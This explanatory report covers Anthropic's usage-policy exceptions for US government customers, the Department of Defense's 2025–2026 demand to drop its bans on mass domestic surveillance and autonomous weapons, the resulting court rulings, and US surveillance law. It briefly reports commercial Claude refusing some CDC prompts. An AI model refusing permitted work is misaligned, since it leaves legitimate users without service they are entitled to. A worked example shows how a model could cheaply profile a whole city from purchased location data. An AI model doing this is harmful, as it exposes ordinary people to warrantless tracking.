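# AI developers' limits on domestic surveillance by government customers, and the US pressure to remove them

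## Background: the companies, the agencies and the two forbidden uses

A usage policy is the part of a contract in which the developer of an AI model lists what customers may not do with it. A general policy never affects most customers, but it forbids much of the ordinary work of defence and intelligence agencies, so some developers write looser terms for them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has written such terms since 2024. Its terms for the US military kept two prohibitions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

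In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to drop both restrictions. The company gave its final refusal in February 2026. President Trump and the Secretary of Defense then moved to shut it out of federal work. Two federal courts, applying different statutes, have since reached opposite conclusions on whether this was legal.

### Usage policies and government exceptions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or use another firm's software that has Claude built in. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, suspend or end their access. The current text took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks its revisions. That is after most of the events in the dispute, but the text still shows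 well enough why a general policy does not suit an intelligence agency.

The policy prohibits anyone from using Claude to track a person by their location, movements, communications or associations without their consent, whether through live monitoring or analysis of data collected earlier. It names facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management as examples. Other clauses prohibit work on weapons, including the software that aims and fires them, and breaking into computer systems without the owner's authorization.

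Intelligence analysts track people without their consent as part of their job, for example when they follow the officers of a foreign army or map the contacts of a suspected trafficker abroad. The rule on tracking depends on the consent of the person watched, not the legal authority of the watcher, so it applies to an intelligence service acting lawfully as well as to a stalker.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a clause that lets the company tailor its restrictions in contracts with "certain governmental customers" to the customer's public mission and legal powers. The clause is at least as old as the version of the policy that took effect in June 2024. Anthropic must judge that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate to limit the harm, so the company itself decides how far to relax the restrictions. A relaxation of this kind is a government exception, and a use that stays forbidden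 even under the exception is a carve-out.

Anthropic's first exceptions to its usage restrictions were narrow. Its 2024 announcement, *Expanding access to Claude for government*, offered Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet through the sections of Amazon's cloud that serve US intelligence and other government customers. Selected agencies could use them for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or give early warning of military activity. All other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, censorship, the design or use of weapons, and malicious cyber operations.

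The exception then grew. By January 2026, the policy for the Department's work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, certain kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the uncontested facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At least some cyber operations thus seem to have gone from forbidden to permitted in less than two years. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (the contract phrase for weapons that act without a human decision) remained in place throughout.

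In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave the fullest public explanation for keeping those two restrictions while giving up so much else. His reasons differ between the two uses. On weapons, he argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, though he allowed that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. That objection could lapse as the technology improves.

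He objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle. The term means monitoring or profiling a country's own people in bulk rather than as named suspects, and he considers this incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. His example was commercially available information, the personal data that anyone can buy from data brokers. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life. In the negotiations, Anthropic also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the official using it had intended. The restriction does not protect people outside the United States, as Rosen pointed out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

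### The parties

Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, a company committed to a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes the company as privately held as of April 2026 and lists Google and Amazon Web Services as the only publicly held companies, or subsidiaries of such companies, that own 10% or more of its stock. Many agencies run Claude on Amazon's cloud. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, negotiated with the Department himself and published the company's refusal under his own name.

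The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, and the court papers mostly use the newer name. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary, set its policy on AI contracts and signed the findings against Anthropic. Emil Michael, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, negotiated with Amodei, and the two exchanged emails and draft contract language between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026. Michael also wrote the four-page memorandum on which the Department based its case that Anthropic was a security risk. He dated it 2 March, two days before the last of those emails.

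Palantir, a data analytics company with long experience in military and intelligence work, brought Claude to many of these users. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI platform. Palantir hosted it in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, which the Department requires for data classified up to secret. Few companies hold that accreditation. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), firms that already know how to meet the government's contracting requirements start with an advantage, and a young AI company could share that advantage by offering its model as part of another firm's product.

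The company that holds the main contract with an agency is the prime contractor, and the supplier of a component may have no direct contract with the agency for that work. Under this arrangement, Anthropic's usage policy reached the Department indirectly. The district court describes it as a policy to which the Department's "platform partners" agreed, and Michael's memorandum refers to terms of service in a contract with the prime contractor. An officer using Claude within such a platform was working under conditions that another company had accepted, and Anthropic could not see what the officer typed.

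### How Claude entered government

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department began using it that year in connection with various military operations, according to an April 2026 appeals court order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

Versions of Claude made for national security customers followed in March 2025, again through partner platforms. Anthropic announced them publicly in June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Only people who work in classified environments may use Claude Gov. Anthropic said it handles intelligence and defence documents better than the ordinary models, is stronger in the languages that matter to these agencies, and refuses less often to work with classified material.

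A refusal by the model is different from a prohibition in the usage policy. A refusal comes from training or from filters around the model, and stops a task even when the contract allows that task. A usage policy is a promise by the customer, and the software may well carry out a task that breaks it.

The first kind of limit can get in a government user's way. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem, and the district court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) took such refusals in general more seriously, counting them among the reasons the Department could doubt that Claude would perform as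 needed.

Meanwhile the Department kept widening Anthropic's access. The Department's security agency vetted the company for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a firm to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, approved Claude to handle the most sensitive categories of unclassified data in the cloud.

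On 14 July 2025, the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO 2025). The ceiling is the most the Department may spend, not a sum it has promised to pay. News reports that mention Anthropic's Pentagon contract usually mean this award. It ran for two years and was a prototype "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract that is exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. Anthropic said it would build prototypes adapted to the Department's data, share findings on performance, and help to anticipate how adversaries might use AI. In August, the company also agreed with the General Services Administration to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

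Amodei wrote that by February 2026 the Department and other security agencies were using Claude widely for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He also wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company, meaning a developer of the most capable models, to deploy on the government's classified networks. Both claims come from the company, which made them during a quarrel in which it had reason to stress its usefulness. But Hegseth did not contradict the general picture, and at a meeting with Amodei that month he credited Claude with "exquisite capabilities".

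Both restrictions remained in Anthropic's usage policy throughout this period. Rosen, who directs a programme on technology policy at Oxford, writes that the administration accepted them when it made the July 2025 award. The court record fits her reading. The Department granted the security clearance while the restrictions were in force, and its files identify no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. The Department argues that it must be able to use the models it buys for every lawful purpose, and that a vendor which excludes some of those purposes holds a veto over military decisions. That may be a sound principle of procurement, but the Department had not applied it to Anthropic during the first year or so of using Claude.

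### The dispute in outline

- Autumn 2025: Talks begin on putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform. The Department asks for an "all lawful uses" term, a clause that lets it use the model for anything the law permits.
- 26 February 2026: Amodei publicly refuses to give up the two carve-outs.
- 27 February 2026: Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and notices dated 3 March invoke two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (section 3252) and the more broadly worded 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (section 4713).
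- 9 March 2026: Anthropic sues in California and also petitions the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which alone may review action under section 4713.
- 27 August 2026: The California district court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims, including those against the section 3252 designation.
- 25 September 2026: The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one.
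- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the appeal as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they make it unsafe to assume that the September ruling will stand.

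Nobody in the litigation argues that the Department has to buy Claude. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and the district court took the same view. A supplier's condition therefore looks weak, since a customer who dislikes it can buy elsewhere, and three other companies already held agreements of the same size. But the Department had worked under Anthropic's condition for more than a year, and when it no longer wanted to, it did much more than change vendors. The dispute raises the question of whether a supplier's condition can bind a state that does not want it.

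## How a government exception is written

Two documents set the terms for a government agency's use of Claude. Anthropic publishes its general usage policy and revises it about once a year. The contract that relaxes this policy for a particular agency is normally private, so outsiders must infer its contents from Anthropic's short descriptions and, in the Department's case, from court papers.

### What Anthropic publishes

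The clause that allows exceptions has the same wording in Anthropic's June 2024 policy and its current one, and it rules out very little. It does not limit exceptions to the United States and its allies or to particular kinds of agency, and it does not list any use that must stay forbidden. Anthropic could have given up its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare without changing its public policy, because those bans are binding only in contracts.

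During the dispute with the Department, an article on exceptions in the *Safeguards* section of Anthropic's help centre gave one example: Anthropic might let carefully selected government bodies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law allows it. The article said bans would remain on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. The company's 2024 announcement lists the same bans except the one on domestic surveillance. The omission probably has no legal effect, since the announcement also kept every restriction it did not expressly lift.

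The article gave foreign intelligence analysis only as an example, so it did not exclude wider agreements with other agencies. The Department had an agreement whose terms, by January 2026, allowed offensive cyber operations. A reader of the article would probably have thought these were forbidden, so the public text gave a poor idea of what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic may not have counted a lawful American operation as "malicious", or it may have meant the list to apply only to the example.

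The 2024 announcement also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are and requires stronger safeguards at higher tiers. Anthropic would have had to make a new decision to extend the exceptions to a model at a higher tier. The company said the limit applied "at present" and promised to evaluate its government partnerships regularly. The general policy does not include the limit or the promise.

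### The terms for the Department

The best public account of the Department's terms is a short passage in the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection". Collection means obtaining new material, for example by intercepting messages, rather than analyzing material an agency already has. The 2024 announcement had allowed only analysis. The word "certain" implies that Anthropic still prohibited some kinds of collection, and its ban on mass surveillance of Americans may account for some of those prohibitions.

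For both intelligence and hacking, the exception accepts the agency's own legal authority in place of the target's consent, because the targets of an intelligence agency never agree.

Anthropic also worded the two carve-outs much more narrowly than the general bans they replaced. The June 2024 policy protected any person from being tracked, while the Department's terms forbid "mass surveillance of Americans", which leaves out foreigners and apparently also an American whom an agency watches as a named suspect. The 2024 policy forbade anyone to produce, modify or design weapons of any kind, while the Department's terms forbid "lethal autonomous warfare", which does not seem to cover a missile fired by a human operator. The court took these two phrases from Anthropic's evidence, not from the contract, and treated them as undisputed.

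| Use | General policy, June 2024 | First exception, 2024 | Department's terms, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Forbidden where it means tracking people without consent | Allowed for selected agencies | Allowed |
| Collecting intelligence | Forbidden where it means tracking people without consent | Still forbidden | Allowed in part |
| Breaking into computer systems | Forbidden without authorization | "Malicious cyber operations" forbidden | Offensive operations allowed |
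| Surveillance at home | Forbidden where it means tracking people without consent | Still forbidden | Mass surveillance of Americans forbidden |
| Weapons | Production, design, modification and distribution forbidden | Design or use forbidden | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden |

Anthropic's general policy became stricter and more detailed as the exception grew wider. The 2024 policy banned weapons in one line. Anthropic now also forbids customers to put weapons on drones or other vehicles, test weapons, or get around export controls on them. The ban on tracking people now covers their online activities and associations as well as their location and communications. An agency without an exception therefore has less freedom than it had in 2024, while the Department had more.

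### Whom the terms bind

Some federal agencies buy Claude through a reseller such as Carahsoft. Anthropic's terms for these buyers bind the agency and its staff directly to the usage policy, and a separate clause requires each side to obey the laws that apply to it. An "all lawful uses" term would keep only the requirement to obey the law.

The Department received its terms through partners such as Palantir, and each partner had to include the limits in its own contract with the Department. A contract generally binds only its signatories. If an officer used Claude for something the policy forbade, Anthropic's most direct complaint would probably be against the partner, and a company that depends on military contracts has little reason to pursue that complaint with the Department.

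Some defence contractors sell the government products that include Claude, and others use Claude to build products that do not contain it. Anthropic's general policy covers the first case fully and the second only in part. An engineer who writes targeting software with Claude's help is subject to the policy because they submit inputs to Claude, but the officer who later runs the finished software submits none and is not subject to it.

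The clause the Department proposed in autumn 2025 would have given the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". A narrower clause could have freed the Department from Anthropic's limits but left its suppliers, who do much of the technical work, under them.

### Federal police and the general ban

Agencies without an exception stay under the general policy, which led to a dispute over law enforcement in September 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The account comes from two anonymous senior officials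 in the Trump administration, and Anthropic declined to comment.

The officials said that in some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work, so a contractor whom Anthropic had refused could not simply switch to a rival. One official thought Anthropic was passing moral judgment on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. Both officials also worried that the company enforced its rules selectively for political reasons and kept the wording vague so that it could interpret the rules broadly.

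The complaint about vagueness is only partly fair. Anthropic's policy of June 2024, which seems to have applied until mid-September 2025, banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application". It permitted two kinds of police work: back-office tasks such as training, summarizing documents and accounting, and the analysis of data to find missing persons. The ban was very broad but clear. Albergotti is right that Anthropic did not define domestic surveillance, a phrase the 2024 policy does not contain. The word "surveillance" occurs only in a heading, above a rule against tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent.

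Anthropic then rewrote the passage on law enforcement. The new version took effect on 15 September, within days of Albergotti's article, but the company had announced it in August. Anthropic said in its *Usage Policy update* (2025) that the rewrite did not change what customers were allowed to do.

The current policy replaces the blanket ban with a list of forbidden uses. It also forbids any law enforcement use that "violates or impairs" people's liberty or their civil or human rights. In 2024, almost the same words limited only the permission to search for missing persons. As a general test, they give much more basis for the officials' complaint than the old ban did, because every arrest impairs somebody's liberty.

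Elsewhere the current text is more precise, mostly in ways that restrict the police. It lists monitoring in law enforcement investigations as an example of forbidden tracking. It also forbids customers from using Claude to make or suggest a decision to investigate, charge or arrest someone. The 2024 version mentioned only criminal justice determinations, such as parole and sentencing. Police and courts may still use Claude for legal research and analysis. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the latest changes clarify existing rules, and the company drew on cases of misuse from the past year, some of which involved surveillance.

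The evidence for a political motive is weaker. The ban dates from June 2024, more than seven months before the Trump administration took office, and Albergotti describes Anthropic's position as long-standing. Anthropic could still be enforcing the rule selectively, but to show that, the officials would need a comparable request that it had accepted from someone else, and Albergotti's article mentions none.

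Albergotti also compares Claude with Microsoft Office. An agency that buys Excel can use it to track weapons or pencils, and Microsoft does not ask which. With an AI model, an agency might pay for a subscription and only then discover that its intended use is prohibited. This is a real drawback, although a contractor can read the general policy before signing. It is harder for a contractor to find out whether Anthropic would grant an exception, because the only criteria the company publishes are the customer's mission, the customer's legal powers and Anthropic's own judgment.

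Claude Gov did not remove the difficulty. In Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, an Anthropic representative said the company had built Claude Gov specifically for the intelligence community and that the service held a "High" authorization for sensitive government work. That authorization concerns the security of a cloud service and does not determine what the customer may do with the model. A source familiar with the matter told Gizmodo that agencies were using Claude for national security, including cybersecurity, but that the usage policy restricted uses related to domestic surveillance.

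As a result, federal police had tighter terms than the military. An FBI agent with a warrant against a named suspect could not use Claude to follow that suspect, because a warrant is not consent, but a military analyst could use it to study foreign targets who had not consented. The exception clause partly explains the difference, since it ties the relaxed terms to an agency's mission. Foreign intelligence is directed at people abroad, while the FBI and the immigration service work mainly on people inside the country, whose surveillance Anthropic was least willing to allow. The FBI also has intelligence duties, so Anthropic could in principle relax the terms for only part of the bureau.

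### How other developers word their general policies

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, forbade "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" in the policy that applied in September 2025. Albergotti takes this to imply that police may monitor people when the law permits it, while Gizmodo says only that the wording may not rule such monitoring out. Both are outside readings, since OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment, but they are plausible because a court or a statute can authorize monitoring without the consent of the person monitored. Under OpenAI's wording, an FBI agent with a warrant would probably need no exception.

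Albergotti found that other developers' restrictions on surveillance came with more specific examples than Anthropic's and often exempted law enforcement. Several of these companies had already loosened their published rules on military work:

- **OpenAI, January 2024.** The company removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. It kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons.
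- **Meta, November 2024.** The licence terms for Meta's Llama models forbade military use and espionage. Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use the models anyway.
- **Google, February 2025.** The company deleted a list of four pledges from its AI principles. They included promises not to build weapons and not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms.

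Meta, much like Anthropic, kept its general ban and exempted chosen customers from it. OpenAI changed the wording of its general policy for everyone. Google's principles covered what the company itself would build rather than what customers could do, so deleting them did not directly change any customer's contract. The deletion did remove a public commitment that employees and critics could cite against a military or surveillance project.

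These differences affect how much a developer has to negotiate. If its general policy does not forbid lawful surveillance, an agency has no exception to negotiate. Anthropic began with some of the broadest bans in the industry, so nearly every piece of defence or police work required its permission. This gave the company more control than its rivals had, but it also meant that officials were repeatedly refused.

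### What Anthropic agreed to give up

When the Department asked Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions, Anthropic agreed to eliminate most of them but kept the two carve-outs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's summary does not list the restrictions Anthropic was ready to drop, but earlier texts suggest what they were. The 2024 exception had kept the bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship and the design or use of weapons. In September 2025, Albergotti reported that Anthropic's policies still prohibited the Department from making weapons with its models. Keeping only the two carve-outs would have meant dropping all of these bans, except where a weapon acted without a human decision or a campaign relied on mass surveillance of Americans.

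The offer also reversed how the exception worked. In 2024 Anthropic had allowed one named activity and kept the rest of its general policy in force, so an agency had to ask permission for any new use that the policy forbade. Under the terms Anthropic was prepared to accept in early 2026, the Department could do anything lawful outside two named activities, and a new use would normally need no permission. The Department would have gained most of what an "all lawful uses" term offers, but it would still have had to accept that a supplier could exclude some lawful work.

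The two sides never signed a contract on these terms, so the wider permissions seem not to have taken effect. They also had not settled the wording of the two carve-outs. Amodei sent the Department a detailed explanation of his proposed limits on 15 January 2026, and he and Michael were still exchanging draft language in early March, after the government had announced its sanctions. The wording mattered because "mass surveillance of Americans" could mean only the secret interception of everyone's messages, which US law already restricts, or could also cover the analysis of location records that an agency has lawfully bought.

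## What a ban on mass surveillance of Americans adds to the law

The Department says it wants Claude only for lawful purposes. It considers the surveillance carve-out unnecessary because, in its view, mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, so an "all lawful uses" term would exclude it too. If that is right, Anthropic risked its government business for a restriction the law already imposes.

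Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), have made the fullest case against the claim. Their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit in March, contains a brief in support of Anthropic. They argue that agencies can lawfully do much of what an ordinary person would call mass surveillance. Both groups campaign on these issues, so they are not neutral, but much of their evidence comes from the government's own memoranda and letters. Whether they are right depends mostly on how an agency gets its data, because US law treats records an agency demands very differently from records it buys.

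### The Fourth Amendment and records held by companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce it. The warrant must describe what the police may search. These rules apply only when the police conduct a "search" in the constitutional sense. To decide whether they did, the Supreme Court has asked since 1967 whether they intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

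In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in some of the records they give to companies. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a bank's copies of a customer's cheques, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned the phone numbers a man had dialled. In both cases the Court reasoned that the customer had voluntarily given the information to the company and had taken the risk that the company would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Smartphone owners give companies their messages, photographs and location data all day, so a literal reading of the doctrine would leave them with very little protection.

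The Court set a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records from wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and that people do not really "share" them because they need a phone to live a normal life. But the Court called its decision narrow, left *Miller* and *Smith* in force and did not decide whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant.

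The U.S. Supreme Court settled that last point on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the bank during a one-hour period. Google supplied anonymous records for 19 phones, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location service. Six of the nine justices still held that the police had carried out a search. Google's service logged a phone's position about 720 times a day, to within 20 metres, while the carriers in *Carpenter* had logged it about 101 times a day and much less precisely.

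The government lost on the main question, but the Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the authorities had compelled a company to hand over records, so the decisions do not settle what happens when an agency buys similar records instead. Resch writes in *Surveillance for Sale* that no court appears to have directly decided that question.

### Foreign intelligence and section 702

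Intelligence agencies work under a separate statute, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). To monitor someone's communications under its original rules, the government must generally persuade a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent, and it needs a separate order for each target. It could not get such orders for the whole population. The Department's claim is therefore strongest if "mass surveillance" means secretly listening to everybody's calls inside the United States, which the law already forbids.

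In 2008 Congress created a broader power, Section 702 of FISA, which lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of non-US persons whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. (A US person is, broadly, a citizen or permanent resident, wherever they are.) The court approves the government's general procedures once a year but does not examine each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the community-run site anoni.net, gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

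Americans write to some of those targets, and the agencies collect their messages too, which officials call "incidental" collection. The FBI and other agencies can later search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant. The FBI reported 7,413 such searches in 2025, up from 5,518 the year before but far below the 119,383 of 2022. Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures into law in 2024, and the drop since 2022 suggests that internal rules can restrain an agency to some degree. The FBI still approves its own searches, though, and members of Congress disagree about whether a court should do so.

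That dispute led to the lapse of section 702 itself. Congress extended the section twice for short periods in April 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), but then failed to agree on a longer renewal, and it was automatically repealed on 12 June. Collection continued because the special court had approved a year of surveillance in March, and existing orders remain valid until they expire, according to *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The approval expires on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target.

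Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees have joined the push to renew the section before the new Congress takes office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

This uncertainty affects the value of an "all lawful uses" term, because what the term permits changes with the law. A use of section 702 data that was lawful when Anthropic and the Department were negotiating could become unlawful in March 2027 and lawful again a month later. A carve-out changes only if the two parties change the contract.

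### Executive Order 12333 and the Department's manual

FISA does not cover all foreign intelligence work. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department, runs many surveillance programmes outside the United States under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order rather than an act of Congress. These programmes need no warrant. They are supposed to target foreigners, but Americans' data often travels through other countries or is stored there.

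ACLU and CDT list press reports since 2013 that the NSA collected nearly five billion phone location records and almost 200 million text messages a day, and that it recorded every mobile phone call in the Bahamas. These reports are more than a decade old and are poor evidence of current practice, but they show the scale on which the agency could conduct surveillance without a court's approval.

The Department's manual 5240.01, issued in 2016, sets rules for its intelligence staff on information about US persons. The protection depends on two definitions that favour the agency:

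- **"Publicly available" information.** The manual lets staff deliberately collect publicly available information about a US person if they reasonably believe that it is necessary for one of the Department's functions. Information counts as public if anyone can get it "by subscription or purchase". A file of phone locations that a broker offers for sale can therefore have the same status as a newspaper.
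- **"Intentional" collection.** Some rules restrict only the intentional collection of information about US persons. If an agency buys a worldwide set of location data in order to study foreigners, it can treat the Americans in the data as unintended. ACLU and CDT object that the agency knows beforehand that they will be there, and that it often keeps and searches their records instead of deleting them.

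The groups are not certain that the Department reads the second rule this way when it buys data. They write that it "may not" consider such purchases intentional collection. Either way, the first definition is enough to permit many purchases.

### Data that anyone can buy

The law is weakest on commercially available information. Phone apps are one major source. A broker may pay the developer of a weather app or a game to include the broker's code, which sends the phone's position to the broker. Advertising is another. When an app sells ad space, an automatic auction sends details of the phone, sometimes including its coordinates, to many possible buyers, and even the losing bidders can keep them. Other companies combine and resell the records. Resch says that Venntel, a broker that has supplied several federal agencies, advertised data from hundreds of millions of devices.

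The Department is among the customers. In a January 2021 memorandum, its Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) acknowledged that it had been buying location data collected from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the American records in a separate database, which staff could search with approval from officials inside the agency. Special Operations Command bought Locate X, a tool that let users draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow any of them elsewhere. The police in *Chatrie* did much the same with Google's records, and the Supreme Court called it a search. Other parts of the Department have bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

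No federal statute clearly stops these purchases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain customer data, but only when it demands the data from a communications or computing service, and the act does not cover data brokers. FISA does not explicitly cover purchases either, and the Department maintains that FISA does not apply to the purchases it makes.

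The intelligence community has itself warned about commercially available information. In a report completed in January 2022 and since declassified, an advisory panel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, wrote that such data "can be misused to pry into private lives", as quoted by ACLU and CDT. The panel observed that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, but that smartphones and connected cars have had that effect.

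The same report set out several theories under which *Carpenter* might not apply to a purchase. The seller may be able to consent to the sale on its own, intelligence work may be a "special need" to which the usual rule does not apply, and some purchases may differ in other ways from the demand for records in *Carpenter*. The DIA went further and argued that the decision was narrow and did not address purchases.

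*Chatrie* has weakened some of this reasoning. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that if phone users have not really shared their location data with a company, it makes little sense for them to lose their rights because the government paid that company. Their argument is persuasive, though Laperruque works for CDT and is not a detached observer. The people tracked by a prayer app or a flashlight app knew even less than Chatrie did about what would happen to their data.

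The government still has some arguments. Immigration and Customs Enforcement claims that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to records tied to an advertising number rather than a phone number, although buyers can often work out whose number it is. Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion in *Chatrie* might also help an agency. He agreed that there had been a search, but his reason was that Google's contract treated the location history as the user's property. A broker could point to app terms that give users no such rights. For now an agency can buy the data and wait for someone to sue, which people are unlikely to do if they do not know that it has bought their records.

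### A worked example: one city for one month

The share of Americans who own a smartphone, 91%, comes from the Court's opinion in *Chatrie*. The other numbers below are assumptions chosen to show the scale.

In a hypothetical city of 500,000 adults, 455,000 have smartphones. A broker has location records for one in five of them, or 91,000 phones. It logs each phone 100 times a day, about as often as the carriers in *Carpenter* did. An agency buys 30 days of this data and gets 273 million records without names. The agency wants to know who the phones' owners are, where they work and whom they meet.

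| Step | Does the agency need a warrant? | What a model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the records | No, on the agencies' reading; no court has decided | Nothing |
| Find where each phone spends its nights and working hours | No | Little, since ordinary software can do this |
| Match those places with a name and an employer, using public and purchased records | No | A great deal, since the records are in many forms and often conflict |
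| List the phones that were together, and work out why | No | A great deal for the reasons, little for the list |
| Read the private messages of the people who met | Generally yes, or an order under FISA | Faster reading, but no change in the legal requirement |

The third step is easier than it looks because few people share both a home and a workplace with someone else. In 2021 a federal appeals court observed that a few points from a person's location history are almost always enough to identify that person. The fourth step might show 40 phones in the same hall on a Tuesday evening. A model that can also read a trade union's public calendar could match the gathering to a listed meeting and add "attended union meeting" to 40 people's files.

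Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to identify the owner of each phone and write a short profile. Covering the whole city would take 45,500 hours, or about 23 years of full-time work, and cost $3.4 million at $75 an hour. Now suppose a model takes one minute per phone and uses ten cents of computing. A hundred copies running at once would finish in about 15 hours, for $9,100. Even at a dollar a phone, the job would cost $91,000, less than 3% of the cost of the analysts. The agency could also repeat it every month.

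Even if the model put the right name to 95% of the phones, it would attach somebody's movements to the wrong person 4,550 times. According to the ACLU and CDT, police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after facial recognition software misidentified them. An error in a secret intelligence file may do less immediate harm than an arrest, but the person is less likely to discover it.

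The agency needs a judge only for the last step, and by then it has a file on everyone in the data. If it instead demanded the same month of records from Google, the demand would be a search under *Chatrie*, and a judge could hardly find probable cause to examine the movements of 91,000 people.

Anthropic's carve-out would prohibit the agency from using Claude for the middle three steps across the whole city, at least if "mass surveillance" includes analyzing purchased data. The law contains no such restriction. Under the carve-out, the agency could still buy the data and use other software or its own analysts.

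### Amodei's argument and the reply

Amodei made a similar case in the negotiations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he told the Department that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve in ways that "existing law was not written to address". In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that a government could, for example, use AI to compile a complete list of the people who disagree with it on any number of issues.

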